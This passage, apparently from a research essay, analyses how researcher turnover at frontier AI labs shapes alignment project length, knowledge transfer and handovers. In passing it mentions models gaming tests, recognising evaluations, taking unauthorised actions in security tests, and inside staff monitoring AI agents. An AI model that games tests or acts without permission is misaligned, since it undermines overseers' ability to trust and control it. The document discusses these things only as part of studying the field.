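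Many people go into alignment research because they care more about the outcome than the credit. For someone who cares only that the work gets done, k becomes the chance that somebody else finishes it. The threshold is still 64%, but a good handover could raise k to that level even if the researcher takes none of the work with them.

All these thresholds are too high, because the formula assumes that people who leave do nothing afterwards. In practice they can start new short projects. If they leave halfway through the four years, they have time for two, worth 4 in total. The table shows how much this lowers the portability that the long project needs.

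| Chance of staying four years | Portability needed if leavers start nothing new | Portability needed if they leave halfway and start short projects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 35% |
| 45% | 64% | 24% |
| 64% | 44% | 4% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

The portability needed also depends on when the researcher would leave. With a 45% chance of staying, someone who would leave after one year needs a portability of 4%, because they would lose little time. Someone who would leave after three years needs 44%, although by then they may have more results to take with them.

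*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their existing work, the more steeply the impact of their new work declined. A researcher whose new employer wants something different would face this penalty whether they had spent the previous two years on one long project or several short ones. The penalty therefore affects the choice between long and short projects only if the long project has made the researcher more specialised. It also gives researchers who leave a reason to look for an employer who will let them continue their work, as Jan Leike continued his at Anthropic.

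The incentive to choose short projects weakens once a long project is under way. After two years, the researcher needs only two more to earn the full 10, while short projects would bring 4 in the same time. With a 67% chance of staying for those two years, continuing has an expected value of 6.7, even if nothing is portable. Short stays should therefore discourage people from starting long projects more than from finishing them.

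An unfinished project can also give a researcher a reason to stay. If starting a long project raised the chance of staying from 45% to 60%, the threshold in the basic formula would fall from 64% to 50%. Anyone who finds that people with long projects stay longer would have to work out which caused which.

### Research on job security and long grants

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a related choice, between a familiar method and a new one that will probably do worse at first but might turn out to be better. A worker has two periods, and an attempt in each one either succeeds or fails. Trying the new method in the first period makes success less likely in that period, but it gives the worker information to use in the second.

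A new method can be less promising and still be worth trying when a worker has more time left, as an invented example shows. Suppose the familiar method works half the time. If the new one succeeds on its first trial, the worker will believe it works 80% of the time, and if it fails, the worker will return to the familiar one. With only one period left, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least 50%. With two periods, Manso's formula lowers that threshold to 38%. With four, it falls to 26%, even if the worker must choose one method for all the remaining periods after the first trial.

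The possibility of leaving pushes the required chance of success back up if the information is useless anywhere else. In that case, a worker with a 67% chance of being there for the second of two periods needs the new method to have a 42% chance of success. If the worker can use the information at the next job, the requirement stays at 38%. Portability therefore matters for risky ideas in the same way as for long projects.

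Manso worked out how an employer should pay someone to try new methods. Ordinary performance pay punishes early failure, so it encourages people to stick with what they know. The best contract in his model tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. Someone who fails first and then succeeds earns more than someone who does the reverse. The employer also has to commit to these terms in advance and give timely feedback. The threat of dismissal discourages slacking but also experimentation.

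Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested these ideas in *Incentives and Creativity* (working paper 2009, journal version 2011) by comparing two groups of American life scientists. The first group was 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research funder, had appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The second was 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

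The Howard Hughes appointments usually lasted five years, and the institute typically renewed them at least once. It chose people instead of projects and let them change direction. If it didn't renew an appointment, it paid for two more years while the scientist looked for other money. NIH grants usually lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project with defined results. NIH was also less forgiving of failure at renewal.

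The economists gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Howard Hughes investigators before their appointment, and dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group. In their preferred estimate, the appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers and nearly twice as many among the 1% most cited. The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse, relative to other papers from the same year, than anything they had written before their appointment. This pattern is consistent with taking bigger risks.

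The two groups published at a similar rate for about three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. If an AI lab offered similar terms and the benefits took as long to appear, more than half of the researchers might leave before then, assuming OpenAI's estimated departure rate. The wait might well be shorter in AI, where many experiments take days or weeks.

The study can't separate the effect of the appointment's length from the effects of the investigators' additional money, freedom and prestige. The institute had also picked them for their promise. They did not publish more papers per dollar of funding than the scientists with NIH grants.

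In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) avoided the selection problem by using hypothetical grants. They surveyed 4,175 American professors and offered each one of these grants, randomly setting the amount between $100,000 and $2 million and the length between two and ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list that included working faster and pursuing riskier projects.

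Doubling the length of a grant lowered the share of professors who chose speed by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. Length had no clear effect on risk-taking on average, but doubling it increased the appeal of riskier projects by about seven points more for professors with a permanent post than for those without one. Professors without a permanent post may face a decision about their job long before a longer grant would make any difference.

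A lab could run into the same problem if it promised a researcher four years of computing power but the researcher expected to leave after two. The effects in the survey were small, though. Changes of 15% to 30%, which funders might realistically make, altered the professors' choices by only one or two points. The professors valued an extra year at about $50,000, on grants that averaged almost $800,000. They were answering questions about hypothetical money, and only about 3% of the people contacted completed the survey.

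*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics for five years before and after they got tenure, meaning a permanent post. Their publication rates rose steeply and usually peaked in the year before the promotion. This happened whether they were promoted six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so the deadline seems to have mattered more than their age.

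After the promotion, the academics' papers cited more unusual combinations of earlier research. About two-thirds of the academics started at least one new topic within five years, though nearly all kept working on an old one. But a smaller share of their papers reached the top 5% by citations. Before the promotion, when they were under pressure to produce results quickly, they may have chosen safer topics, but other scientists found more of their papers useful.

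This seems to conflict with the Howard Hughes study, where more security came with more highly cited papers. The difference may be that the Howard Hughes investigators could still lose their appointments, while professors with permanent posts face no similar test. About 15% of the investigators lost theirs at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, and only the second review depended clearly on what they had achieved. This explanation would fit Manso's theory, in which tolerating early failure works best when later success is rewarded.

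Unusual work became more common gradually, without a sharp change at promotion to a permanent post, so experience may explain some of the increase. The sample also leaves out everyone who failed to get a permanent post, and Tripodi and colleagues say their results don't prove cause and effect.

All three empirical studies concern the length of funding, job security or tolerance of failure, not how long someone expects to stay. A biologist whose three-year grant runs out normally keeps the same university post and laboratory. By contrast, an alignment researcher may have an open-ended contract and a patient manager and still expect to leave within two years because a rival will offer more money. Longer guarantees from the employer would do little to change that researcher's plans.

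Chief executives who are about to retire are a closer comparison, because they know roughly when they will leave. Manso cites two studies of company data that found short-term decisions were more common among these executives and in firms whose big investors tended not to hold shares for long. Unlike AI researchers, retiring executives no longer need to impress a future employer, so a researcher who plans to change jobs might work harder than the executive on anything that will look good within a year.

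### What people at AI labs describe

Some accounts from the labs support the idea that portability influences which projects researchers choose. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything that might make the company look bad. He said this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because nobody wants to put a lot of time into something they may not be able to publish.

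He was talking about publication and did not say that people planned to leave. But a paper is the easiest part of a project to take to another employer, so strict review makes the rest of the model's reasoning apply more strongly. If the company might block publication, a researcher risks four years of work on a four-year project but only one on a one-year project. His is also a single anonymous account, and researchers may want to publish simply because they think other people should know the results.

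Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial work, and that OpenAI then still had room for research without an obvious product. He thought this would probably be harder now.

Staff at Google DeepMind describe a similar change. Nolan reported that some researchers there thought work on improving and selling Gemini was displacing long-term, open-ended science. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

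At DeepMind, short projects may cause high turnover, whereas in the project-choice model high turnover leads to short projects. If the company cuts back on long-term research, people who want to do it will leave. The current and former staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public and low morale, so the loss of long projects was at most one of several reasons. DeepMind has also gained staff in robotics and machine learning for science, where long-term work may still have a place.

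None of these studies or accounts links safety researchers' expected tenure to their choice of projects. The incentive to choose short projects is plausible, and evidence from other fields mostly supports it, but the size of its effect on alignment researchers is unknown. The effect could be close to zero if most of them would have chosen short projects anyway.

### Other reasons for short projects

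Many researchers think there is no time for long projects because they expect AI to be able to replace top researchers within a few years. Recent forecasts have moved in that direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress a lot. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

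Their previous forecasts had been later. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. They changed their forecasts mainly because of a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

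A four-year project that starts in December 2026 would end at least three years after the date these forecasters consider likely. Someone who agrees with them may choose short projects even if they are certain to stay in their job. In the earlier example, let x be the chance that human research stops mattering after one year. The long project is then worth 10(1 − x), and the short ones are worth 2 + 6(1 − x), because the researcher completes the first in any case. The two are equal when x is 50%, so a researcher who thinks x is higher should choose the short projects, unless AI systems could use the unfinished long one.

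The same belief could affect how people record their work. Hilton told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." That attitude would produce quick projects with poor records, which are harder for a successor to use. An outsider could easily mistake these problems for the effects of high turnover.

Some people who take short timelines seriously may still have reason to choose long projects. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover probably have the most influence if automation comes fairly soon. Strategies that take a long time to produce results are more valuable if it comes later,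 and postponing them can do harm. A field that puts everyone on one-year projects would therefore be badly prepared if automation came later than forecast.

Product deadlines may also keep projects short. If a lab releases a new model every few months, its safety researchers need answers before each release. Managers may then choose the projects, giving the same short assignments to someone who intends to stay for ten years as to someone who has already accepted another job. Better retention would not lengthen these projects, because the researchers would still need time protected from release deadlines.

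Short projects can also be better science. According to Transformer, getting publishable results in biology or astrophysics can take an entire six-year doctorate, while AI experiments are much quicker. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. He was explaining why conferences are too slow for the field, but at that pace a four-year study could also end up describing models that nobody uses any more.

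Fast feedback can make a series of short projects worth more than one long one. If each of the four projects in the example benefits from the last and is worth 20% more than the one before, their total rises from 8 to about 10.7, compared with 10 for the long project. The short projects would then be the right choice for the researcher and the field even if nobody left. In Manso's theory, timely feedback is also essential because people without it may waste time on bad ideas.

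A research line can last for years and still consist of short projects. Chris Olah's work on neural networks, for example, has produced a series of papers since 2017, each useful on its own. Turnover does more harm to research on questions that can't be split up this way. A one-year project can't show whether a training method still keeps a model honest after several years of further development.

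### How to tell the causes apart

The four explanations make different predictions about who will choose short projects and what would lead them to choose longer ones.

| Cause | Who should choose shorter projects | What should make projects longer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected departure | People who expect to leave soon, mainly when they can take little of the work with them | Better odds of staying, or permission to publish along the way |
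| Short AI timelines | People who expect superhuman AI soon, at any employer | Later forecasts or a deliberate slowdown |
| Product deadlines | Teams whose work feeds into a release | A move to a team without release dates |
| Fast feedback | Everyone in areas where experiments are quick | Slower or more expensive experiments |

Changes in forecasts offer one way to test whether timelines, rather than the prospect of leaving, determine the length of researchers' projects. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change by August. The large shift came in November. If timelines determine project length, researchers should have planned much shorter projects after November but not after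 August. Professors with permanent posts should have done the same, even though they have little reason to worry about leaving. However, many researchers have their own views about timelines, and those at the labs may have seen the acceleration before the forecasters did.

A better test would compare people in the same team. Whenever someone starts a project, the lab could ask how long it should take, how long they expect to stay, when they expect superhuman AI and how much of the work they could use elsewhere. Team members share deadlines and run the same kind of experiments, so neither factor would explain differences in the length of the projects they choose. If people who expect to leave soon choose shorter projects than teammates with the same AI timelines, their expected departure is probably part of the reason.

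The answers on portability would make the test more convincing. Someone who plans to leave has little reason to avoid a long project that they can continue at their next employer, so likely leavers and stayers should differ less when projects are more portable. Short timelines, by contrast, should discourage long projects whether or not they are portable. The lab would have to keep the answers from managers, because few people will tell their employer that they plan to resign.

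An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Mannix and Loewenstein took this approach to managers in *Managerial Time Horizons and Interfirm Mobility* (1993). For alignment researchers, someone could adapt Myers and Tham's survey and ask each participant to choose between a four-year project and four short ones. The survey would randomly assign participants to assume that they will probably stay for two years or for six, and that they can or can't publish along the way.

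The small size of the field would limit what such a survey could detect. If 400 participants each made one choice, the comparison between a two-year and a six-year stay would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Testing whether permission to publish changes that difference would require comparing four groups of 100, with a margin of about 20 points. Asking each person about several pairs of projects would help, but the answers would still be about imaginary jobs. Labs could check the answers against their planning documents and staff records, which should show what people chose to work on in the months before they left.

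## What the field gains when researchers move

When a researcher changes jobs, the old lab loses what they know, but another employer may gain it. The field benefits if the gain is larger than the loss. No such comparison exists for alignment researchers, so the best numbers come from patents and from the computer industry of the 1990s.

### How methods spread to rivals

A badly aligned model could do harm whichever company trained it, so a good safety method is worth more if several labs use it. When Jan Leike moved to Anthropic, for example, a second lab began to study weak-to-strong generalisation. Papers also spread methods, but the laser builders Collins studied succeeded only with help from someone who had worked with a similar laser. The easiest way to get such help is to hire the person.

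Economists call this learning by hiring. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal measured it in *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) by counting how often companies cited a new recruit's earlier patents before and after the move, with similar patents as a comparison. On average, companies cited the recruit's patents about 219% more than they otherwise would have, or roughly 32 times instead of 10. But almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work, and their role diminished surprisingly little over time. Colleagues do learn from a recruit, but a lab that hires a safety researcher for only two years may keep only part of the knowledge they brought.

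Using data on Danish firms from 1999 to 2004, Ulrich Kaiser, Hans Christian Kongsted and Thomas Rønde found in *Does the mobility of R&D labor increase innovation?* (2015) that when research workers changed jobs, the combined patenting of their old and new employers rose. The old employer's patenting also increased if the worker had gone to another firm that patented, perhaps because former colleagues stayed in touch. This is close to a direct test of whether the gain from mobility exceeds the loss, and the result favours mobility. It may not carry over to frontier labs, though, because patents are public and a former colleague at a rival lab may not be free to say much.

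A move can also spread knowledge that speeds up the race between labs, because people who know how to make a model safer often know something about making it more capable.

### Job-hopping in Silicon Valley

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) use a simple model to explain why frequent job changes might help a whole industry. Several firms try to design the same computer component, and the quality of each design is a random number between zero and some maximum. The firm with the best design hires the other firms' staff and supplies every computer maker. On average, a single firm's design would reach half of the maximum quality, while the best design from g firms would reach g/(g + 1) of it, or 83% for five firms.

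The drawback is that firms and their staff invest less in skills if they expect to part, because a future employer will get some of the benefit. In the model, adding another firm is still worthwhile if workers who move get more than (g − 1)/(3g − 1) of the value they help produce in the new job, where g is the number of firms. That threshold is 20% with two firms and 29% with five, and it never exceeds a third.

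The economists then used US survey data from 1994 to 2001 to measure how often people changed employers. Their main sample was 2,972 college-educated men in the computer industry. In an average month, 1.95% of them did so, which is about 21% a year if the rate is steady. SignalFire's figures imply that about 18% of OpenAI's staff leave in a year, so OpenAI's turnover is not unusual by this standard.

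The monthly rate of job changes was 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley than in other computer clusters. Men elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, possibly because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. However, Fallick and colleagues found no clear statewide effect when they counted only moves within the computer industry. Outside that industry, people in Silicon Valley did not change jobs noticeably more often than people elsewhere.

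These figures show that people moved, but the study did not measure whether the moves produced better computers. Rebitzer also thought the argument applied to few industries. According to *In Silicon Valley, job hopping contributes to innovation*, frequent moves make sense only where the technology is so uncertain that it is worth paying for many experiments, including many that fail.

Computer makers could test rival components and buy the best one, but nobody can yet test which alignment method will work on a model far more capable than today's. Researchers may therefore move to the lab with the most computing power or the highest pay, even if another lab has the better method.

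### Leaving an employer that won't support the work

Researchers who move can save a line of research that their employer has stopped supporting. The risk of losing staff also gives companies a reason to treat safety work better. Fortune (2024) argued after Leike's resignation that engineers might avoid companies they considered reckless, and that Anthropic had so far gained the most from this. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly over the same concern.

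It is hard to tell how strong this pressure is. OpenAI lost many of its safety staff in 2024 and still went on to disband or merge several more safety teams, although it had other reasons too. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules and shift towards products also caused friction with researchers, though the company said it remained committed to publishing. Some of the unhappy researchers left, but a company short of people to build products may accept losing them.

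Researchers also need somewhere better to go. After MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, Abram Demski lost research time to looking for funding. Being free to move helps someone in his position only if another employer or funder wants the same work done.

### Newcomers and settled assumptions

People who have worked together for years may stop questioning their shared beliefs. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a computer simulation to study how an organisation can learn from its members while also teaching them its mistakes.

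The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. The organisation has 50 members, who start with random beliefs. On each fact, a member may be right, be wrong or have no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", which stands for the beliefs built into its rules and procedures, and which starts with no opinions at all. Two things happen in each period:

1. Wherever a member disagrees with the code, they adopt its view with probability p1. March calls this socialisation.
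2. The code moves towards the majority view of those members who are right about more facts than it is. A second number, p2, sets how quickly.

Nobody in the simulation can check the facts directly. Over time, the members' beliefs and the code become identical, including some that are false, and then learning stops. The organisation ends up knowing more if its members adopt the code slowly, because it can learn only from people who disagree with the code.

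March then gave each member a fixed chance of leaving in every period and replaced those who left with random newcomers. He measured the code's accuracy after 20 periods. Turnover lowered accuracy when members adopted the code slowly, but moderate turnover raised it when they adopted the code quickly (p1 = 0.9).

On average, the newcomers are right about only a third of the facts, fewer than the people they replace. They become useful after adopting most of the code's beliefs while keeping one or two of their own that are right where the code is wrong. When p1 is 0.9, such a disagreement lasts only about one period on average, so the organisation keeps running out of people to learn from. When p1 is 0.1, it lasts about ten periods, and the organisation needs new people much less.

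Turnover matters more if the world changes. In another version, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. A belief that was right at the start and never revised would have a 68% chance of being right after 25 periods and a 56% chance after 50. Without turnover, the code improved at first and then got worse until it was no better than chance. When 10% of members left in each period, it stayed moderately accurate. A later simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, added more features of real organisations and also found that a low level of turnover helped.

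AI changes quickly, so a lab's beliefs can go out of date. Suppose a safety team assumes that its models can't tell a test from real use. That was true when the team designed its tests, and everyone who has joined since has learned to rely on those tests. A researcher who comes from a lab where a model has already recognized a similar test is more likely to question the assumption.

But the simulation is a weak argument for losing people from a frontier lab. March's organisation has a fixed size, so it can take on a newcomer only when someone leaves. A growing lab can hire newcomers and keep its existing staff. At the growth rates that Zeki Data reported, 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, 49% of OpenAI's and 21% of DeepMind's would have arrived within the past year even if nobody had left, so these labs already have plenty of new people.

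Who joins may matter more than how many join. March points out that turnover helps much less if an organisation hires people who already share its views, and labs that recruit mainly from one another may be doing this. He also found that turnover always lowered what the average member knew, even when it made the organisation's official beliefs more accurate. An alignment project that depends on its members' tacit knowledge could therefore suffer from a level of turnover that improves the lab's official beliefs.

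### Evaluators who know the labs

Outside evaluators gain staff who know how a frontier lab works. Rival labs mostly have such staff already. Like the visitors to the laser laboratories Collins studied, evaluators learn more if they know what to ask. An evaluator who has worked on safety inside a lab has a better idea of which tests a lab might have skipped and which records to request.

Two researchers made this move in 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He wanted governments and companies to be able to limit the pace of AI progress, but doubted they would find the political will while outsiders could not see what was happening. A company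 could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He hoped METR could show that independent checks are possible, which would give companies a reason to fix their problems.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team around the same time. According to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he worked on stress-testing alignment and on the science of post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026) that he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. At METR he planned to study what causes misalignment and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

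Much of what Engels learned from stress tests should be useful at METR, which can apply it to several companies' models. His work on post-training may be harder to continue, because it is easiest for people who can change how a lab trains its models. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models, at the same level as its own staff. If it keeps that promise, people who leave for an evaluator will lose less than those who left in 2024, at least if they want to study Anthropic's models. But they will still not be part of the discussions in which a lab decides how to train its next model.

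Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that Bilal Chughtai had also resigned from DeepMind that month and had warned that AI might be progressing faster than alignment research. METR's gain is easy to see because Benton and Engels announced it, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind has published an account of how the departures affected the projects left behind.

### Bengio's call and the case for staying

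In the letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs. He addressed it to people he had trained and people who had built on his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that each company must reach self-improving AI before its rivals.

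He offered the researchers an alternative: LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in the month of the letter, and he wrote that it now lacked time and people. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to move, although he could also say he is only asking them to do what he has done himself.

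Bengio admitted there were reasons to stay, since staff at the labs have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, had made a stronger version of this point in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). He imagined a company that is in a hurry and does not take misalignment very seriously, but employs about ten people who do. They would have little influence and could not delay a product, but they could put in place safeguards that need few resources, such as monitoring the company's AI agents. Researchers elsewhere could develop those safeguards in advance, but someone inside would have to install them and keep them running.

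If this is right, the harm from a departure depends on how many people remain. A lab with two hundred safety researchers might manage without one, while a lab with ten might lose the only person who understands its monitoring. A few people who follow Bengio's advice could do more good at a small organisation that badly needs them, but if everyone followed it, the companies with the strongest models would be left with the staff who worry least about safety.

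Some people who stay are as alarmed as those who leave. Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager, still works at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction to Benton, leaving the research funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025. He works on the character of its Claude models, a job that would be very hard to do from outside the company.

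Staff can also pressure their employers collectively. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described later pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to such concerns, though both companies were also investigating unauthorised actions by their models. A letter from former employees would probably have worried the companies less, because former employees can't go on strike.

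The case for staying is stronger at some labs than at others. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that making a lab more powerful might be good if that lab will act more responsibly than the others, but that this can't be true of every lab. It also points out that some very important safety work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, happens outside the labs.

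Bengio and Shlegeris disagree mainly about what safety staff achieve by staying. If the staff's work mostly removes obstacles to the next release, they may be speeding up the race. If they install safeguards that the company would otherwise do without, their departure makes its models more dangerous. Each is probably true of some teams.

### When a move is a net gain

Whether the field gains from a particular move depends on three things: how much of their knowledge the researcher may legally take along, whether the new employer will use it, and whether the old lab still needs it. An invented example shows how these combine. Suppose a researcher's knowledge of a project is worth 10 to any lab that uses it. Then

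gain elsewhere = 10 × share they may take × chance that the new employer uses it

loss at the old lab = 10 × chance that it still needs the knowledge × share they did not hand over

The table assumes that the researcher may take 60% of the knowledge (except in the fourth row) and hands over half of it before leaving (except in the last row). The new employer has an 80% chance of using the knowledge if it continues the research line and a 20% chance if it does not. The old lab has a 90% chance of still needing the knowledge if the project is active and a 10% chance if the lab has dropped it.

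| Situation | Gain elsewhere | Loss at the old lab | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old lab has dropped the project, new employer continues it | 4.8 | 0.5 | +4.3 |
| Project is active, new employer continues the line | 4.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 |
| Project is active, new employer wants something else | 1.2 | 4.5 | −3.3 |
| Project is active, new employer continues the line, but the researcher may take only 20% | 1.6 | 4.5 | −2.9 |
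| Project is active, new employer continues the line, and the researcher hands over 80% | 4.8 | 1.8 | +3.0 |

The example counts only knowledge of one project. It leaves out the researcher's general ability, the person who fills the vacant post, and any harm from a faster race. It also treats the knowledge as equally useful everywhere, although an evaluator that examines three labs might get more use out of it than any one of those labs would.

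The legal limits matter least for published theory such as the work on debate. A confidentiality agreement can cover unpublished results even when the researcher is free to join a rival. The results of failed experiments are especially likely to stay at the old lab, since few labs publish them.

Among the documented cases, agent foundations at MIRI is closest to the first row, because MIRI no longer wanted the work and its former staff continued it. Chris Olah's moves resemble the second row, since his new employers supported his research while his old ones still had some use for it. Sutskever and Leike's departure from OpenAI is harder to place, because Anthropic continued part of the plan, but OpenAI had publicly committed to the same problem for another three years and still needed people who understood it.

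How much the field gains from Benton and Engels moving to METR depends mostly on what METR is able to examine. If it has good access to several labs' models, the two researchers' experience could improve safety at companies where they never worked. Without that access, they would know what to ask but couldn't check the answers, and the field would gain little to make up for their old teams' loss.

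## Passing a project on: records, overlapping staff and AI systems

A thorough handover can greatly reduce what a lab loses when a researcher leaves. Nobody seems to have measured how much departing alignment researchers hand over, but it is easier to work out what a successor needs and how much of that the labs already write down. Some labs also hope that an AI system could be the successor, and Anthropic has run two relevant experiments.

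### What a successor needs

Someone who inherits a two-year study of why a model games its tests needs code that still runs and the data and saved models behind the earlier results. They also need to know what failed and why their predecessor made the choices now built into the code. Some of the predecessor's knowledge will be tacit, so the two also need time together. The table compares these needs with what labs usually publish. (A system card is the safety report a lab releases with a new model.)

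| What the successor needs | What it is for | Typical research paper | Typical system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Repeating the last result before changing anything | Often, in a tidied form | No |
| Data and saved models | Comparing new results with old ones | Sometimes, but rarely for unreleased models | A general description |
| A log of failed attempts | Not repeating them | A few at most | Rarely |
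| Reasons for decisions | Knowing what is safe to change | For the main choices | For safeguards and the release |
| Time with the predecessor | Asking about what nobody wrote down | No | No |

Papers are weakest as records of failed work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues complain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that scientists usually publish only what worked and leave out promising ideas that they tried hard to make work but couldn't. DeepMind's post about its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders is a useful exception, but it required a team willing to spend time writing them up.

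An internal log would take much less time. If an entry on an abandoned idea takes half an hour to write, a thousand entries take 500 hours. A single four-month project takes nearly 700 working hours, so the log saves time overall if one entry in a thousand stops someone from repeating such a project. People have to find and read the right entry, though, and finding it gets harder as the log grows.

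System cards cover more ground. According to *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026), OpenAI's cards run to dozens of pages. They describe how the company trained a model, which safety tests it ran, how capable the model is in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, what safeguards the company added and what risks remain. This information helps an outsider judge one release, but a new researcher could not learn from it why a test has 460 prompts when the folder contains 500.

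Internal documents may contain the answers to such questions, but staff have to be able to find them. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them. This is one anonymous account, and it concerns procedures more than research.

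Open-source code is the easiest part of a project to pass on, because a successor can use it at any employer. Someone still has to maintain it, as the decline of Google's Lucid library showed. The choice of models matters too. All projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which produced both experiments described below, use models that anyone can download, so a fellow who leaves can rerun the work elsewhere. That would be impossible with an unreleased Claude model.

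### Limits on publication

Researchers often explain their work from beginning to end only when they write a paper. If they expect their lab to block the paper, they may never write that explanation, though a lab that publishes very little can still keep excellent records for its own staff.

DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers should do less damage, because the authors still write the paper. But at DeepMind's departure rate, estimated from SignalFire's figures, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of five authors will leave within those six months. Outsiders who read the paper later would then have fewer authors to ask. The company may also have replaced the model that a safety result describes by the time the paper appears.

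Restrictions can cause departures as well as make them more damaging. According to Obsolete, Miles Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024.

After its models acted without permission in security tests, Anthropic recently said it was setting up a regular process for publishing alignment findings beyond those in its system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. It also publishes periodic risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of them but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming information it could have withheld and explained its thinking in detail. A successor would find those explanations useful, but the reports are about the risks of Anthropic's models, so they are unlikely to list the dead ends in a particular research line.

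### Overlapping staff and rotating leaders

Time with a predecessor is expensive because the lab pays two people to do one job for a while. One way to guarantee that time is to always have two people who know a research line well, and to start training a replacement as soon as either leaves.

At OpenAI's estimated leaving rate of 0.20 a year, a line of research that depends on one person has a 55% chance of losing that person within four years. If two people know the work, that knowledge is lost only if the second leaves before a replacement for the first is ready. If the two decide independently whether to leave, and a replacement takes six months on average to hire and train, the chance of this happening within four years is about 11%. It falls to 6% if a replacement takes three months and rises to 16% if it takes a year. All three figures would be higher if the two were friends who would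 leave together.

Rotating leadership offers a different kind of overlap, because everyone knows the handover date in advance. OpenAI adopted it in 2025 for its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that judges which safeguards a model needs. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leaders would serve one-year terms, to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". At the time, Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had led the group for about two months.

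A year is a short time to run a committee whose decisions may matter for much longer, and OpenAI's other safety leaders often served for less. None of the three heads of its Preparedness team held the job for a year. Aleksander Mądry left the post in July 2024, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then held it for about eight months, and Dylan Scandinaro held it for about five months in 2026. All three moved to other work at OpenAI, so their successors could still ask them questions. Candela had also helped to prepare the team's new rulebook before moving, and the spokesperson expected him to stay involved in some way.

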